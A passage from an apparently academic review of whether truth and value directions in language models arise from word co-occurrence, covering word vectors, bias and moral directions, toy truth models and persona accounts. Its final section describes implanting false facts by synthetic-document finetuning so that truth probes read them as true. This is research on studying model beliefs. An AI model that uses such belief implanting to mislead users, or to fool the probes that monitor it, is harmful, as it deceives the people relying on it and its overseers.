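| First digit | Second 0, third 0 | Second 0, third 1 | Second 1, third 0 | Second 1, third 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | −1.10 | −1.10 | 1.10 |
| 1 | −1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | −1.10 |

The second row is minus the first, so the table has rank 1. The model can predict the third digit from one number, whose sign it flips each time it reads a 1. The sign shows whether the first two digits match, which no pair count contains. Golowich and colleagues point out that rank 2 is enough for longer versions of this task, which researchers believe are intractable to learn from samples. A low-rank table can therefore come from simple word statistics or from a calculation, and we can't tell which from its rank.

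### Shapes that co-occurrence predicts

Better evidence for the counting account comes from its predictions of particular shapes. Karkada and colleagues derived a loop for months, an open curve for historical years and a map-like arrangement for US states, and they found all three in both word vectors and the activations of large language models.

They also prove that a linear probe can recover a word's position in time or space from such vectors, and they confirm this for years in Wikipedia word vectors. Gurnee and Tegmark had earlier used linear probes to read dates and coordinates from language models. Since these probes also work on word vectors, their success on a language model doesn't show that the model has learned more than which words occur together.

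Karkada and colleagues found that word vectors for the months still form a loop after the counts for pairs of months are removed. They used a table of word-pair counts for 25,000 words and vectors with 1,000 entries. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. They changed only the table used to make the word vectors and did not train a language model on text without those pairs.

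"May" had to be left out of that test because it is also a verb. In a language model, when the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the representations of the months become more circular from one layer to the next. Karkada and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't explain this improvement.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* makes a similar comparison for categories. If words co-occur less the farther apart they are on a tree of categories, the strongest patterns after the first should separate broad branches, such as plants and animals, and weaker ones should separate narrower branches, such as birds and fish. The paper tested this on many 15-word trees, using the token vectors of Google's Gemma 2B. The vectors matched the predicted patterns clearly better than they did when randomly reassigned to words.

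The same theory offers a second explanation for an earlier finding. Park and colleagues found that the step from a general concept to a specific one, such as from "animal" to "bird", is roughly perpendicular to the vector for the general concept. They explained that this is useful because a model can then change the kind of animal without affecting whether it is an animal. But vectors computed from co-occurrence alone show nearly the same right angles. An orderly arrangement of concepts is therefore weak evidence that a model has a special mechanism for using them.

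These results concern Gemma's token vectors, the part of a language model that most resembles word2vec. Truth and honesty directions come from activations.

### Facts that appear together often

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked directly at activations for factual relations, such as which instrument a musician plays. For each relation, they used eight examples to fit a linear map from the subject's activation ("Miles Davis") in a middle layer to the final activation, from which the model predicts the object ("trumpet"). They then used the map to edit the subject's activation to try to make the model name a different instrument, such as "guitar", and recorded how often this worked.

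They also counted how often each subject and object had appeared in the same training sequence, searching about two trillion tokens for the OLMo models. The success rate of the edits correlated with these joint counts at 0.82, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for that of the object. Success rates were consistently above 90% once the average joint count passed about 1,000 for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. This held whether a relation reached that count early or late in training.

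This finding links co-occurrence to linear structure in the activations of real language models, but we would expect that link whether the directions encode concepts or word statistics. A text in which "Miles Davis" and "trumpet" appear together usually also says that he played it. More such texts would therefore help a model learn the fact, but they would also strengthen the association between the two terms in a model that learns only associations.

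In one exception, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time when given a few examples, but the linear edit worked only 44% of the time. The stars and their constellations had appeared together only about 21 times on average. The model could evidently recall many of these facts without a single linear map that worked for all of them.

### Contexts that occur only once

The free-vector theory assumes that the training text could fill in the table of contexts. It often can for short contexts, but longer ones can be rare. A search described in *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) returned 851,000 matches for "I was a panda" but only five for "I believe I was a panda", of which two were independent. Storage is also a problem. According to *Infini-gram* (2024), a table of all five-word sequences in a text of 1.4 trillion tokens would take 28 terabytes. With a vocabulary of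 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible sequences of 20 tokens, and hardly any of them have ever been written.

Older language models that did work from stored counts had to shorten the context. After "London is the biggest city in", a model that counts three-word sequences can use only "city in", and London no longer affects the prediction. Modern models use the whole sentence, even if nobody has written it before. There can't be a stored vector for such a sentence, so the network has to compute one from its tokens. (Models do reuse some stored text. Merrill and Elazar (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, found that sequences of more than four tokens were less often new in model output than in human writing.)

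The assumption that every context vector can be set freely leaves out this computation. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) point out in *Structure Before Collapse* that if every context occurs only once, and so has one next token, the theory predicts that contexts with the same next token will share a vector and all others will be equally far apart, however similar their meanings. If different words followed "Mary broke the" and "John smashed the", their vectors would be as far apart as those of any two contexts.

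They tested this by training small transformers on artificial languages. In one language, each of 800 inputs combined an identification number, a shade and a kind of shape, such as "768, dark red, small circle". Each input had one correct answer out of eight, here "red circle". After 30 passes through the data, the largest model gave similar vectors to inputs that shared only a colour or only a shape, which the theory doesn't predict. By 10,000 passes, this similarity had weakened and the vectors had moved towards the predicted arrangement. Large language models usually see most of their training text only a few times, so the early result probably applies to them better.

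This experiment doesn't rule out counting at the level of single words. "Dark red" and "light red" occur with the same four answers, so pair counts would group them together even though no complete input ever repeats. A network could combine learned associations for individual words to place an unseen input near similar ones. The argument from unseen contexts shows that a language model is more than a record of contexts and what followed them, but not whether it combines word associations in some simple way or computes something that depends on the sentence's meaning.

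Truth directions raise this problem. When a model reads a new sentence, it computes a new activation vector at the full stop. Factorization describes how the last layer converts a context vector into predictions, so it applies even less directly to a direction in a middle layer. Neither the proof for word vectors nor its extension to next-token training explains how the earlier layers produced the vector at the full stop.

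### How much depends on the particular text

Two studies followed models through training to see when they go beyond average statistics. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They measured how strongly, on average, each kind of token draws on each other kind, and what information it receives on average. They then replaced what the heads did in a given text with these averages.

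Early in training, this made almost no difference to how well three Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, predicted real text. The averages became inadequate around the time the models learned to continue patterns from earlier in the same text, and the gap then widened. Adler and colleagues also used the averages to predict how each token's mean activation changes from layer to layer, and a predictor built from co-occurrence did worse. But the averages correlate strongly with co-occurrence, and they suggest this is why co-occurrence seems to affect the geometry of real models so strongly.

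Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, tested co-occurrence more directly. They trained models on transcripts of conversations with young children, which include notes about the scene. Every word had two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech, so a model had to learn that the "book" in a scene and the "book" in a conversation go together. For 100 nouns, they then measured how much better the models predicted the spoken word when the scene contained the matching object than when it contained a different one.

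In transformers, joint counts of the two tokens explained more and more of the difference between nouns at first, then less, while the benefit of the matching scene kept growing. Mamba-2, a newer design without attention, showed the same pattern, as did a transformer trained on images and conversations about them. In the LSTM, an older design, the counts explained more and more throughout, but the matching scene hardly helped.

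Wu and colleagues also found attention heads that carry information from the object in the scene to the place where the model predicts the spoken word. They measured surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct word. After 20,000 training steps, switching these heads off raised surprisal from 4.77 to 5.62, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads left it at 4.76.

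They conclude that co-occurrence can't fully explain what the models learned. The falling correlation shows that differences in the counts stop explaining which nouns benefit most. But this could happen even if the model learned the links from co-occurrence, because after enough examples of every pair, more examples may add little. The levels that Merullo and colleagues found would fit this pattern. A much simpler predictor that added up the PMI between the spoken word and everything in the scene would also benefit from a matching object. The experiment with the heads identifies the route by which the object affects the prediction, but a simple association between two tokens could affect it by the same route.

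## Can word counts alone yield a direction for a value?

The invented counts for "honest", "loyal", "liar" and "cheat" produced an honesty axis because the honest and dishonest terms appeared near different words. Researchers looked for similar axes in real word vectors years before the current work on truth and honesty directions.

### Pleasant and unpleasant words

Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to study attitudes that people may be unable or unwilling to state. Participants sort words into categories, and the speed of their choices indicates which concepts they associate. Most people, for example, link flowers with pleasant words more readily than they link insects with pleasant words. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) repeated a range of these tests on word vectors. It used GloVe vectors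 trained on web text, which *Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* (2019) puts at 840 billion words.

Their measure compares a word w with a set A of, say, pleasant words and a set B of unpleasant ones:

s(w, A, B) = (average of cos(w, a) over A) − (average of cos(w, b) over B).

The cosine of two vectors is their dot product after both are scaled to length 1. The average of several dot products with w equals the dot product of w with the average vector. So when all vectors are scaled to length 1, the score is the projection of w onto the average of A minus the average of B, multiplied by the length of that difference. This is a difference-in-means score like those used for truth directions, but with word vectors instead of activations.

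The word vectors reproduced the human preference for flowers over insects, as well as prejudices about race and gender. They also reflected facts, such as how many men and women work in different careers. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) repeated the test with larger, independently compiled lists of emotional words. It again found that European-American names were closer to the positive words than African-American names were, but it found no clear difference between men's and women's names. The main result therefore doesn't depend on a few well-chosen words.

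### Scales between opposites

The association test compares groups of words. *Semantic projection* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a direction can also rank individual things the way people do. The researchers also used GloVe, with 300 entries per vector, trained on 42 billion tokens of web text. To build a scale for danger, they took three words for each end, such as "safe", "harmless" and "calm" at one end and "dangerous", "deadly" and "threatening" at the other. They averaged the nine differences between a word at one end and a word at the other, which gives the same direction as subtracting one group's average from the other's. They then projected the names of animals, sports or cities onto the scale and compared the scores with ratings from 25 people.

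Across 52 combinations of a category and a feature, the median correlation with the human ratings was 0.47, or 0.61 after adjusting for disagreement among the raters. The correlations ranged from 0.94 for the gender of first names to −0.15 for the cost of cities. For danger, the feature closest to a value, the method worked in every category tested.

A scale might work only because a few extreme items, such as whales, often occur near words like "huge". Grand and colleagues therefore removed the ten most extreme items from each of the 31 combinations with clearly significant results. The median correlation fell from 0.62 to 0.50, but agreement between raters fell by a similar amount, so the scales also ranked less obvious cases.

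The subtraction was essential. Projecting onto only one end of each scale gave a median correlation of 0.18 for the "more" end and 0 for the "less" end. This fits the model of Korchinski and colleagues, in which subtracting one word's vector from another's cancels the attributes the two words share.

### How far to trust vector arithmetic

Analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen" are the best-known evidence that differences between word vectors have meaning, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. To complete "a is to a* as b is to ...", a program computes a* − a + b and returns the nearest word, normally excluding the three words in the question. When Linzen (2016) allowed those words in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, the nearest word was b itself in 93% of cases.

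Even with those words excluded, a program can often find the right answer without using the difference. Linzen found that the nearest neighbour of b was correct for 70% of plurals, since words like "banana" and "bananas" already lie close together. Moving in the opposite direction still solved 45% of them. Over all categories, the full method scored 60% in one set of vectors, against about 24% for the nearest neighbour alone. It beat the simpler methods in every category, so the differences contain information, but less than the raw score suggests.

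*Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) showed that the same rule had distorted claims about bias. Given "man is to doctor as woman is to ...", the usual program returned "gynecologist", but the rule prevented it from returning "doctor". Without the rule, it returned "doctor". Removing the rule also lowered accuracy on the standard analogy test from 74% to 21%, mostly because the program repeated a word from the question. The paper also describes a group that accidentally ran an analogy backwards and, by looking further down the list of answers, still found one that seemed to confirm the expected prejudice.

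Nissim and colleagues accept that word vectors encode human biases, citing Caliskan and colleagues as evidence, but they object to using analogies to measure those biases. The association test and semantic projection avoid the main problem with analogies because they score every word on a fixed axis instead of searching for a nearest neighbour. But they still depend on the researchers' choice of words. In Grand and colleagues' data, the line between a single pair of opposites lay on average 57 degrees from the mean of the other eight lines for the same feature.

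### Verbs that people should and shouldn't do

In 2019 Sophie Jentzsch and colleagues asked whether text also contains a record of moral norms. *The Moral Choice Machine* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2020) extended that work. The method has two stages. The first scores about 20,000 verbs with Caliskan and colleagues' formula, using word vectors trained on Google News, and keeps the fifty highest as "Do's" and the fifty lowest as "Don'ts".

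The words that defined the positive end included "honest" and "loyal", but also "rainbow" and "vacation". The negative end had "murder" and "evil" alongside "vomit" and "accident". The resulting Do's include "comfort" and "appreciate", but also "brunch" and "sightsee", and the Don'ts include "torture" and "slander", but also "rot" and "suppurate". The direction looks more like a measure of pleasantness than of morality. The Don'ts also include "exculpate", which means to clear someone of blame. Schramowski and colleagues explain that the word is related to wrongdoing in meaning and context. A direction that reflects only which words tend to appear together would produce this kind of error.

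The second stage uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a sentence into one vector. The encoder was trained on labelled examples as well as running text, so this stage no longer tests what word counts can do alone. For each verb, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between a question such as "Should I kill?" and each of two answers, "Yes, I should" and "No, I should not". They subtracted the "no" similarity from the "yes" similarity and averaged the result over ten forms of the question.

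These scores correlated at 0.73 with the scores from the word vectors. The comparison used no human ratings. All the verbs came from the two extremes of the first list, which probably makes the correlation higher than it would be for ordinary verbs. The encoder ranked "kill time" above "kill people", but it scored "trust humans" and "pursue the truth" about as badly as "harm animals".

### A moral direction in BERT

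The next studies replaced the encoder with Sentence-BERT. BERT is a transformer that learns by filling in missing words, and Sentence-BERT is a version trained further on pairs of sentences. In *BERT has a Moral Compass* (2019), Schramowski, Turan and colleagues reported that switching to Sentence-BERT raised the correlation with the word-vector scores from 0.73 to 0.88.

*Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021) compared moral scores from a language model with people's answers. It put 64 verbs into the question templates, computed a vector for each verb, and ran principal component analysis on the vectors. It called the leading axis the moral direction. Scores along this axis correlated at 0.78 with the yes-or-no answers of 29 students in Darmstadt, and at 0.79 with those of 234 people online. The axis also identified the more acceptable statement in 84% of 966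 pairs, such as shooting at a paper target and shooting at a person.

Some of the disagreements were large. On a scale from −1 to 1, "eating meat" scored −0.6, while the online participants gave it 0.8. "Helping old people" scored 0.1, while the participants gave it 0.9.

The method computes the axis without moral labels, but the result depends heavily on the choice of verbs. The researchers used the earlier studies to pick clearly positive, negative and neutral verbs. With three random sets of common verbs, the correlations with the human answers were 0.64, 0.60 and −0.01. However, a different set of Do's and Don'ts gave scores that correlated at 0.92 with those from the original set. The direction is therefore stable when the starting verbs differ morally, but moral difference isn't always the main way in which verbs differ.

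For comparison, the researchers also averaged the GloVe vectors of the words in each sentence, and found only a weak correlation with the human answers. The averaging may explain this poor result, so it doesn't show that word vectors lack moral information. Along a fixed direction, the score of an average is the average of the words' scores. "Kill time" could therefore rank above "kill people" only if "time" scored higher than "people", and the same order would then hold with any other verb.

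Sentence-BERT's success depends on its extra training. In *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022) applied the method to five languages. They first averaged each model's activations over a sentence, then trained models on pairs of sentences labeled by how their meanings relate. The table gives the correlations with the human answers from the earlier study. XLM-R and mBERT are multilingual models.

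| Model | English | Arabic | Czech | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, averaged | 0.65 | −0.10 | 0.12 | −0.18 | 0.62 |
| XLM-R, averaged | −0.30 | −0.07 | −0.03 | −0.14 | 0.10 |
| Single-language models, averaged | −0.13 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| XLM-R, after sentence-pair training | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Single-language models, after sentence-pair training | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

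The extra training may have added moral information, or it may have made existing information the strongest pattern in the vectors. The table doesn't show which, because principal component analysis would miss a moral direction that accounted for only a little of the variation. Even after the training, Hämmerl and colleagues found that the models relied heavily on individual words and often misread negation.

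### Wings and passengers

Airplanes have wings, and airplanes have passengers. Both statements are generally true, but only the first describes something airplanes have because they are airplanes. Psychologists call wings a *principled* property and passengers a merely *statistical* one. Some have argued that people could not learn this distinction through association, since sentences of both kinds have the same form.

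Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2024), in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, tested whether language models make this distinction. They first asked 84 people to rate 208 statements, such as "Airplanes have wings", from −3 (completely false) to 3 (completely true). That statement received 2.9, and 2.6 with "because they are airplanes" added. The same addition lowered the rating for passengers from 1.8 to 0.6. The participants also estimated each property's prevalence, such as how likely an airplane is to have wings. Principled properties tend to be more prevalent, but the "because" ratings distinguished the two kinds of property almost as well after the researchers controlled for prevalence.

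They then took six small transformers, including BERT and GPT-2, and measured the cosine between the vectors for a kind of thing and a property, such as "airplanes" and "have wings". Principled properties had higher cosines than statistical ones, but the difference largely disappeared in all six models after controlling for prevalence. The cosines mostly reflected how often things of a kind have a property, and hardly reflected whether they have it because of the kind of thing they are.

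The researchers could question GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly, so they gave these models the same rating task as the human participants. With prevalence controlled, GPT-3.5's "because" ratings barely separated the two kinds of property (t = 2.05, where values above about 2 are statistically significant). GPT-4's ratings separated them clearly (t = 5.18). For individual items, the correlation with human judgments was between 0.21 and 0.28 for the BERT-type models, 0.49 for GPT-3.5 and 0.61 for GPT-4.

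The contrast between the small models and GPT-4 is hard to interpret because the method changed along with the model. The cosine between two vectors is a crude measure, and BERT might contain the distinction in a form that cosine doesn't detect. The comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is fairer because both answered the same questions, but OpenAI hasn't published their sizes or training data, so we don't know what caused the improvement. Still, GPT-4's answers can't be explained by prevalence alone, and it is a 2023 model, far behind current ones.

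Word vectors show that associations are enough to produce a direction for pleasantness or danger, so finding a value direction in a large language model doesn't show that the model represents the value as a concept. The success of word vectors also doesn't show that the large model's direction comes from associations alone, since different processes can rank the same items in much the same way. GPT-4's ratings show that a language model's answers can reflect a distinction that simple similarity scores mostly miss. But Hu and colleagues didn't examine GPT-4's activations, so their study doesn't show whether any direction inside the model separates wings from passengers.

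## Why would a next-word predictor separate true statements from false ones?

Pleasant and unpleasant words appear near different words, which is enough to give word vectors a direction for pleasantness. A truth direction can't arise in quite the same way, because true and false sentences can use the same words. Together, "Paris is in France" and "Tokyo is in Japan" contain the same words as "Paris is in Japan" and "Tokyo is in France". Next-word training also doesn't label sentences as true or false, and it rewards a model for predicting both kinds. Ravfogel and colleagues propose that a model would still separate true and false statements because whether a text has been reliable so far helps to predict what comes next.

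### False statements cluster

According to the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false statements with other false ones. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat. A model that detects the first falsehood can therefore give "flat" a higher probability after "the Earth is".

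Ravfogel and colleagues checked whether real text has this property using *MAVEN-Fact* (2024), a collection of articles that labels each mention of an event by whether the event happened. They kept the 71,274 mentions with a definite label, which came from 2,913 news articles. Of these mentions, 2.09% were marked false. Both events were false in 0.09% of pairs from the same article, about twice the 0.044% expected if they were independent.

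This only weakly supports the hypothesis. The labels in *MAVEN-Fact* describe how the text presents an event, so an accurate report that two companies did not merge contains a "false" event. The figures therefore show that denials cluster in news articles, not that errors or lies do. The effect is also small. If one event is denied, the chance that another is also denied rises from 2.1% to about 4.3%. Because denials are rare, knowing one event's label reduces uncertainty about another's by only about 0.0003 bits on average. Falsehoods may cluster much more on conspiracy websites, but these figures don't measure that.

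### How much a model gains

Ravfogel and colleagues then built an artificial world in which the hypothesis holds by design. Each training example has four tokens: a subject x, an attribute y, a second subject x′ and a second attribute y′, as in "Paris France Tokyo Japan". Every subject has one correct attribute. With probability ρ, both attributes in an example are correct, and otherwise both are random. Let the latent variable T be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

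Suppose there are A possible attributes, and a model has memorized the correct one for every subject. If it ignores T, the best it can do is to give the correct second attribute the probability α = ρ + (1 − ρ)/A, and each wrong one β = (1 − ρ)/A. (A random attribute is occasionally the correct one.) Its average loss is the entropy of these probabilities:

L(without T) = −α log α − (A − 1) β log β.

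A model that knows T has no loss on true examples, where the attribute is certain, and a loss of log A on false ones, where all attributes are equally likely. Its average loss is

L(with T) = (1 − ρ) log A.

As A grows, α approaches ρ, and the second term of the first formula approaches (1 − ρ) log A − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ). The terms with log A cancel in the difference, which leaves

L(without T) − L(with T) → −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ) = H(ρ).

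This is the binary entropy of ρ, the average uncertainty about T. With many attributes, a random one is almost never correct, so the second attribute reveals T. A model that ignores T up to that point has to predict T and the attribute together.

For very large A, the gain approaches a maximum of 1 bit per example at ρ = 0.5 (using base-2 logarithms). It approaches 0.72 bits at ρ = 0.8 and only 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99. With 20 attributes and ρ = 0.8, the gain is 0.64 bits. A model that does not use T then assigns the correct second attribute a probability of 81% in every example, while one that uses T assigns it 100% in true examples and 5% in false ones.

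A model can learn which pairs are true in this world from pair counts alone. With these numbers, "France" follows "Paris" about 16 times as often as it would by chance, so the pair has a high PMI. But pair counts don't help with T, because the second attribute is statistically independent of the first subject alone and of the first attribute alone. So a predictor that added up the PMI between a candidate attribute and each earlier word would favour "Japan" after "Tokyo" equally strongly whether the first pair was true or false. To do better, a model has to compute whether the first two tokens match and use the result two tokens later.

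### How a small transformer does it

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on this task. At each position, the model applies a matrix W to the vectors of the tokens so far, averages the results and adds the average to the current token's vector. It then normalizes the sum (rescales it to a fixed length), as most transformers do at every layer.

Training gave W a simple structure. A subject contributes its memorized attribute with a plus sign and itself with a minus sign. An attribute contributes the subject it belongs to with a plus sign and itself with a minus sign. The contributions of a true pair cancel:

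(−Paris + France) + (Paris − France) = 0.

Those of a false pair don't:

(−Paris + France) + (Tokyo − Japan) = −Paris + France + Tokyo − Japan.

The model thus compares the attribute it has memorized for the subject with the one it observes, and only a mismatch leaves a remainder. In general, though, the contributions differ in strength, and a true pair leaves a remainder too. If the subject contributes −a₁ times itself and b₁ times its attribute, and the attribute contributes a₂ times its subject and −b₂ times itself, the squared length of the remainder is smaller for a true pair than for a false one by 2a₁a₂ + 2b₁b₂.

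Normalization turns this difference in length into a difference that a linear probe can detect. The activation at the attribute also contains one vector for the token and one for its position, each of length 1. If all four strengths are 1, and we leave out what W contributes for positions, the numbers are as follows.

| Pair | Squared length of the activation | Position entry before normalization | Position entry after normalization |
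|---|---|---|---|
| Paris France | 2 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Paris Japan | 3 | 1 | 0.58 |

Before normalization, the position entry is the same for every pair. Afterwards it is larger for true pairs, because normalization divides it by a smaller length. A probe that uses only this entry, with a threshold of 0.64, classifies every pair correctly.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no linear probe can separate true statements from false ones without normalization. Before normalization, an activation is the sum of a part that depends on the subject and a part that depends on the attribute. Along any direction, the scores of "Paris France" and "Tokyo Japan" therefore add up to the same total as the scores of "Paris Japan" and "Tokyo France". If both true pairs scored above a threshold and both false pairs scored below it, the totals would differ. The same argument rules out a truth direction in simple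 averages of word vectors.

The model also uses the difference in length to make its predictions. At the second subject, it normalizes a sum that includes the remainder from the first pair. This sum is shorter after a true pair, so normalization enlarges the second subject's memorized attribute and sharpens the prediction. After a false pair, the prediction is flatter, and the correct attribute ties with the one memorized for the first subject.

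### Facts first, truth later

In a less restricted version, Ravfogel and colleagues trained all the parameters, including the token vectors and the attention. They used 512 subjects, 512 attributes and ρ = 0.99, so only one example in a hundred was false. The model memorized the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches of 128 examples. At that point it predicted them with near certainty even after a false first pair. After about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, a linear probe suddenly began to separate true examples from false ones. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the memorized attribute after a false first pair.

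This order makes sense, because the model can't detect a mismatch before it has memorized the correct attribute. Truth encoding took longer to appear when false examples were rarer. It still appeared at ρ = 0.999, where by the formula above it saves only about 0.011 bits per example. It did not appear at ρ = 1, where there are no false examples and the trained attention soon concentrates on the current token instead of the first pair.

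The artificial language has no grammar, and each subject has just one attribute, so Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the training with English sentences. They took simple factual statements from the CounterFact dataset and joined them in pairs that were either both true or both false. Small transformers with up to nine layers first memorized the facts and then separated true from false almost perfectly in the last layer. But each model learned only one relation, such as where people work, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would use the same direction for different kinds of fact. That generality made the original findings about truth directions interesting.

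### Signs of the same thing in large models

They also tested two large models trained on ordinary text. They prompted Llama 3 8B with sentences about which language a person speaks, preceded by other sentences of the same kind. The correct language was 4.55 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. They then steered the model with the difference in means between true and false statements in layer 11, at a strength of 3, which tended to raise the probability of the correct language, even after false sentences.

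The hypothesis predicts both results, but the first also has a narrower explanation. After two sentences that give the wrong language for a person, a model could continue the pattern of wrong languages without representing truth in general. A stronger test would put false statements about one subject before questions about another.

Ravfogel and colleagues followed three measures on CounterFact statements in Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published copies saved during training. The table shows how often the model completed a fact correctly, how much more uncertain its prediction was after false statements than after true ones, and how well a probe told the two contexts apart.

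| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Extra entropy after false context | Probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.286 | 0.67 |
| 40,000 | 72.7% | 0.329 | 0.76 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.83 |

Memorization rose fastest early on, and the extra uncertainty kept growing after memorization had levelled off. But the two phases overlapped, possibly because new facts keep appearing in the web text the model is trained on. In Pythia, the separation builds up gradually over many layers, and there was no sign that normalization creates it. The toy model therefore shows one way next-word training can produce a truth direction. Large models seem to use a different mechanism, which nobody has yet described in comparable detail.

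### Reliable and unreliable authors

An earlier paper, *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023), suggests that reliable sources resemble each other. For example, two news organizations may share a formal style and many beliefs. A model could group such sources into a truthful persona, infer from the beginning of a text whether the text fits that persona, and continue it accordingly.

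Joshi and colleagues tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with a popular misconception. Before the model Alpaca began its answer, a linear probe used the model's activations for the question to predict whether the answer would be truthful. The probe's F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses, was about 65%, modestly better than chance. The probe can't have been detecting whether the answer was true, since the answer didn't exist yet. Joshi and colleagues think it probably responded to the style of the question or to false assumptions in it.

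They then finetuned Alpaca (trained it further) on truthful answers to some of the questions. On unrelated questions, the share of answers judged truthful rose from 39% to 74% when an automatic judge scored them, and from 32% to 58% when the researchers did. Finetuning on untruthful answers lowered these shares to 10% and 7%. Finetuning on ordinary question-and-answer data did not improve truthfulness. This suggests that the model learned something more general than individual facts, but it could partly be a habit of contradicting the question, since Joshi and colleagues note that "no" is often the correct answer in TruthfulQA. On a different set of misconceptions, truthful finetuning raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

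Joshi and colleagues' best evidence that the training text matters comes from artificial arithmetic. They trained small transformers on equations written by several "agents" using invented operators, each of which had a true and a false meaning, such as addition and subtraction. In one version of the text, two agents nearly always used the true meanings and two nearly always used the false ones. In another, each agent was truthful about different operators, so no group was generally truthful. For each version, they trained probes on half of the operators to predict whether the model's answer would be true, then tested the probes on the other half. The probes did better when the text contained a truthful group, and their results varied widely when it didn't.

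The models behaved in a similar way. One agent used the true meanings of three operators, and the training text never showed it using a fourth. When that text contained a group of truthful agents, the model gave the true meaning for the fourth operator as well. When it didn't, the model tended to give the false meaning, because the most similar agent in the training text had used it. The true equations could be the same in both cases, but the cases differed in whether agents that were right about one operator tended to be right about the others.

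Probes on the last layer could also recover both the true and the false answer to an equation, whichever kind of agent was writing. Joshi and colleagues infer that the model computes both answers and then outputs the one that fits the persona.

Both accounts say that a model infers a latent variable because it helps with prediction, but they differ in how the model can infer it. In the arithmetic experiment, a token identifies the agent, and on the web a formal style or a familiar source might do the same. A direction learned from such clues could encode a surface regularity, such as how official a text sounds. The four-token world has no such clues, so telling a true example from a false one requires knowing the facts. Real text provides surface clues and also reflects the facts, so learning to use both would help a large model predict it. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments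 don't show which features define the truthful persona, or whether those features have a real connection to truth.

### What happens when the training text changes

If a truth direction depends on what the training text supports, then changing the text should change which statements score as true. Researchers can test this by implanting a false fact, usually through synthetic document finetuning. They have one language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat the false fact as established, then train another model on them.

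Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, by training it on documents that stated them. One set of documents gave the usual temperature for baking a cake as 450°F instead of 350°F. They trained truth probes on general-knowledge questions unrelated to the implanted facts. For most of the facts, the probes classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false. The exceptions were the most blatant falsehoods, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

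Describing the false fact persuasively in the model's instructions, without changing the model, produced a similar result. But models that had only read about the fact often abandoned it when challenged, while finetuned models usually defended it. A truth probe can therefore give the same reading for a claim the model took from its prompt as for one it learned in training. The probe's score may depend on what the conversation so far treats as true, as well as on what the training text treated as true.

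The implanted facts still differed somewhat from ordinary ones. Slocum and colleagues put 20 false and 20 true facts into a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained new probes to tell false from true, testing each on a fact left out of its training. The probes identified most of the false facts but failed on the most plausible ones, including all those about events after the model's original training data ended. Their success on the other facts doesn't show that the model represented those facts as false, because one such probe relied partly on how hypothetical or unusual a statement seemed, and the synthetic documents contained more words for surprise than normal web text.

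*Social Priors* tested a broader set of claims by training copies of Qwen3-32B on documents that attributed different motives to the users of AI systems, such as helping others or exploiting them. It then compared each copy's activations along the original model's truth direction, which was derived from unrelated statements. In each copy, the claims from its own training documents were further towards "true" than the competing claims, and this held when the claims were negated.

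A method that needs no examples labelled true or false gives a similar result. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) translated the activations in a model's middle layers into words and measured how strongly words like "false", "wrong" and "incorrect" appeared. These words were prominent when the original Qwen3-8B processed a false fact. In models finetuned on one false fact each, they remained prominent for other false facts but not for the implanted one, so the finetuning had not simply disabled the response to falsehood.

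In all these experiments, training also made the false claims more likely as text, so likelihood could explain part of the change. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) finetuned Qwen3.6-27B on two versions of question-and-answer pairs about recent events, with the same false outcome, similar questions and similar length. In one version, the answers came from a model instructed to assert the falsehood. In the other, they came from a model that had read a coherent story in which the outcome was true, along with its consequences. Models trained on either version stated the false outcome. But a truth probe mostly scored the false outcome as more true than the real one after training on the story-based answers, whereas it often still scored the real one as more true after training on the instructed answers.

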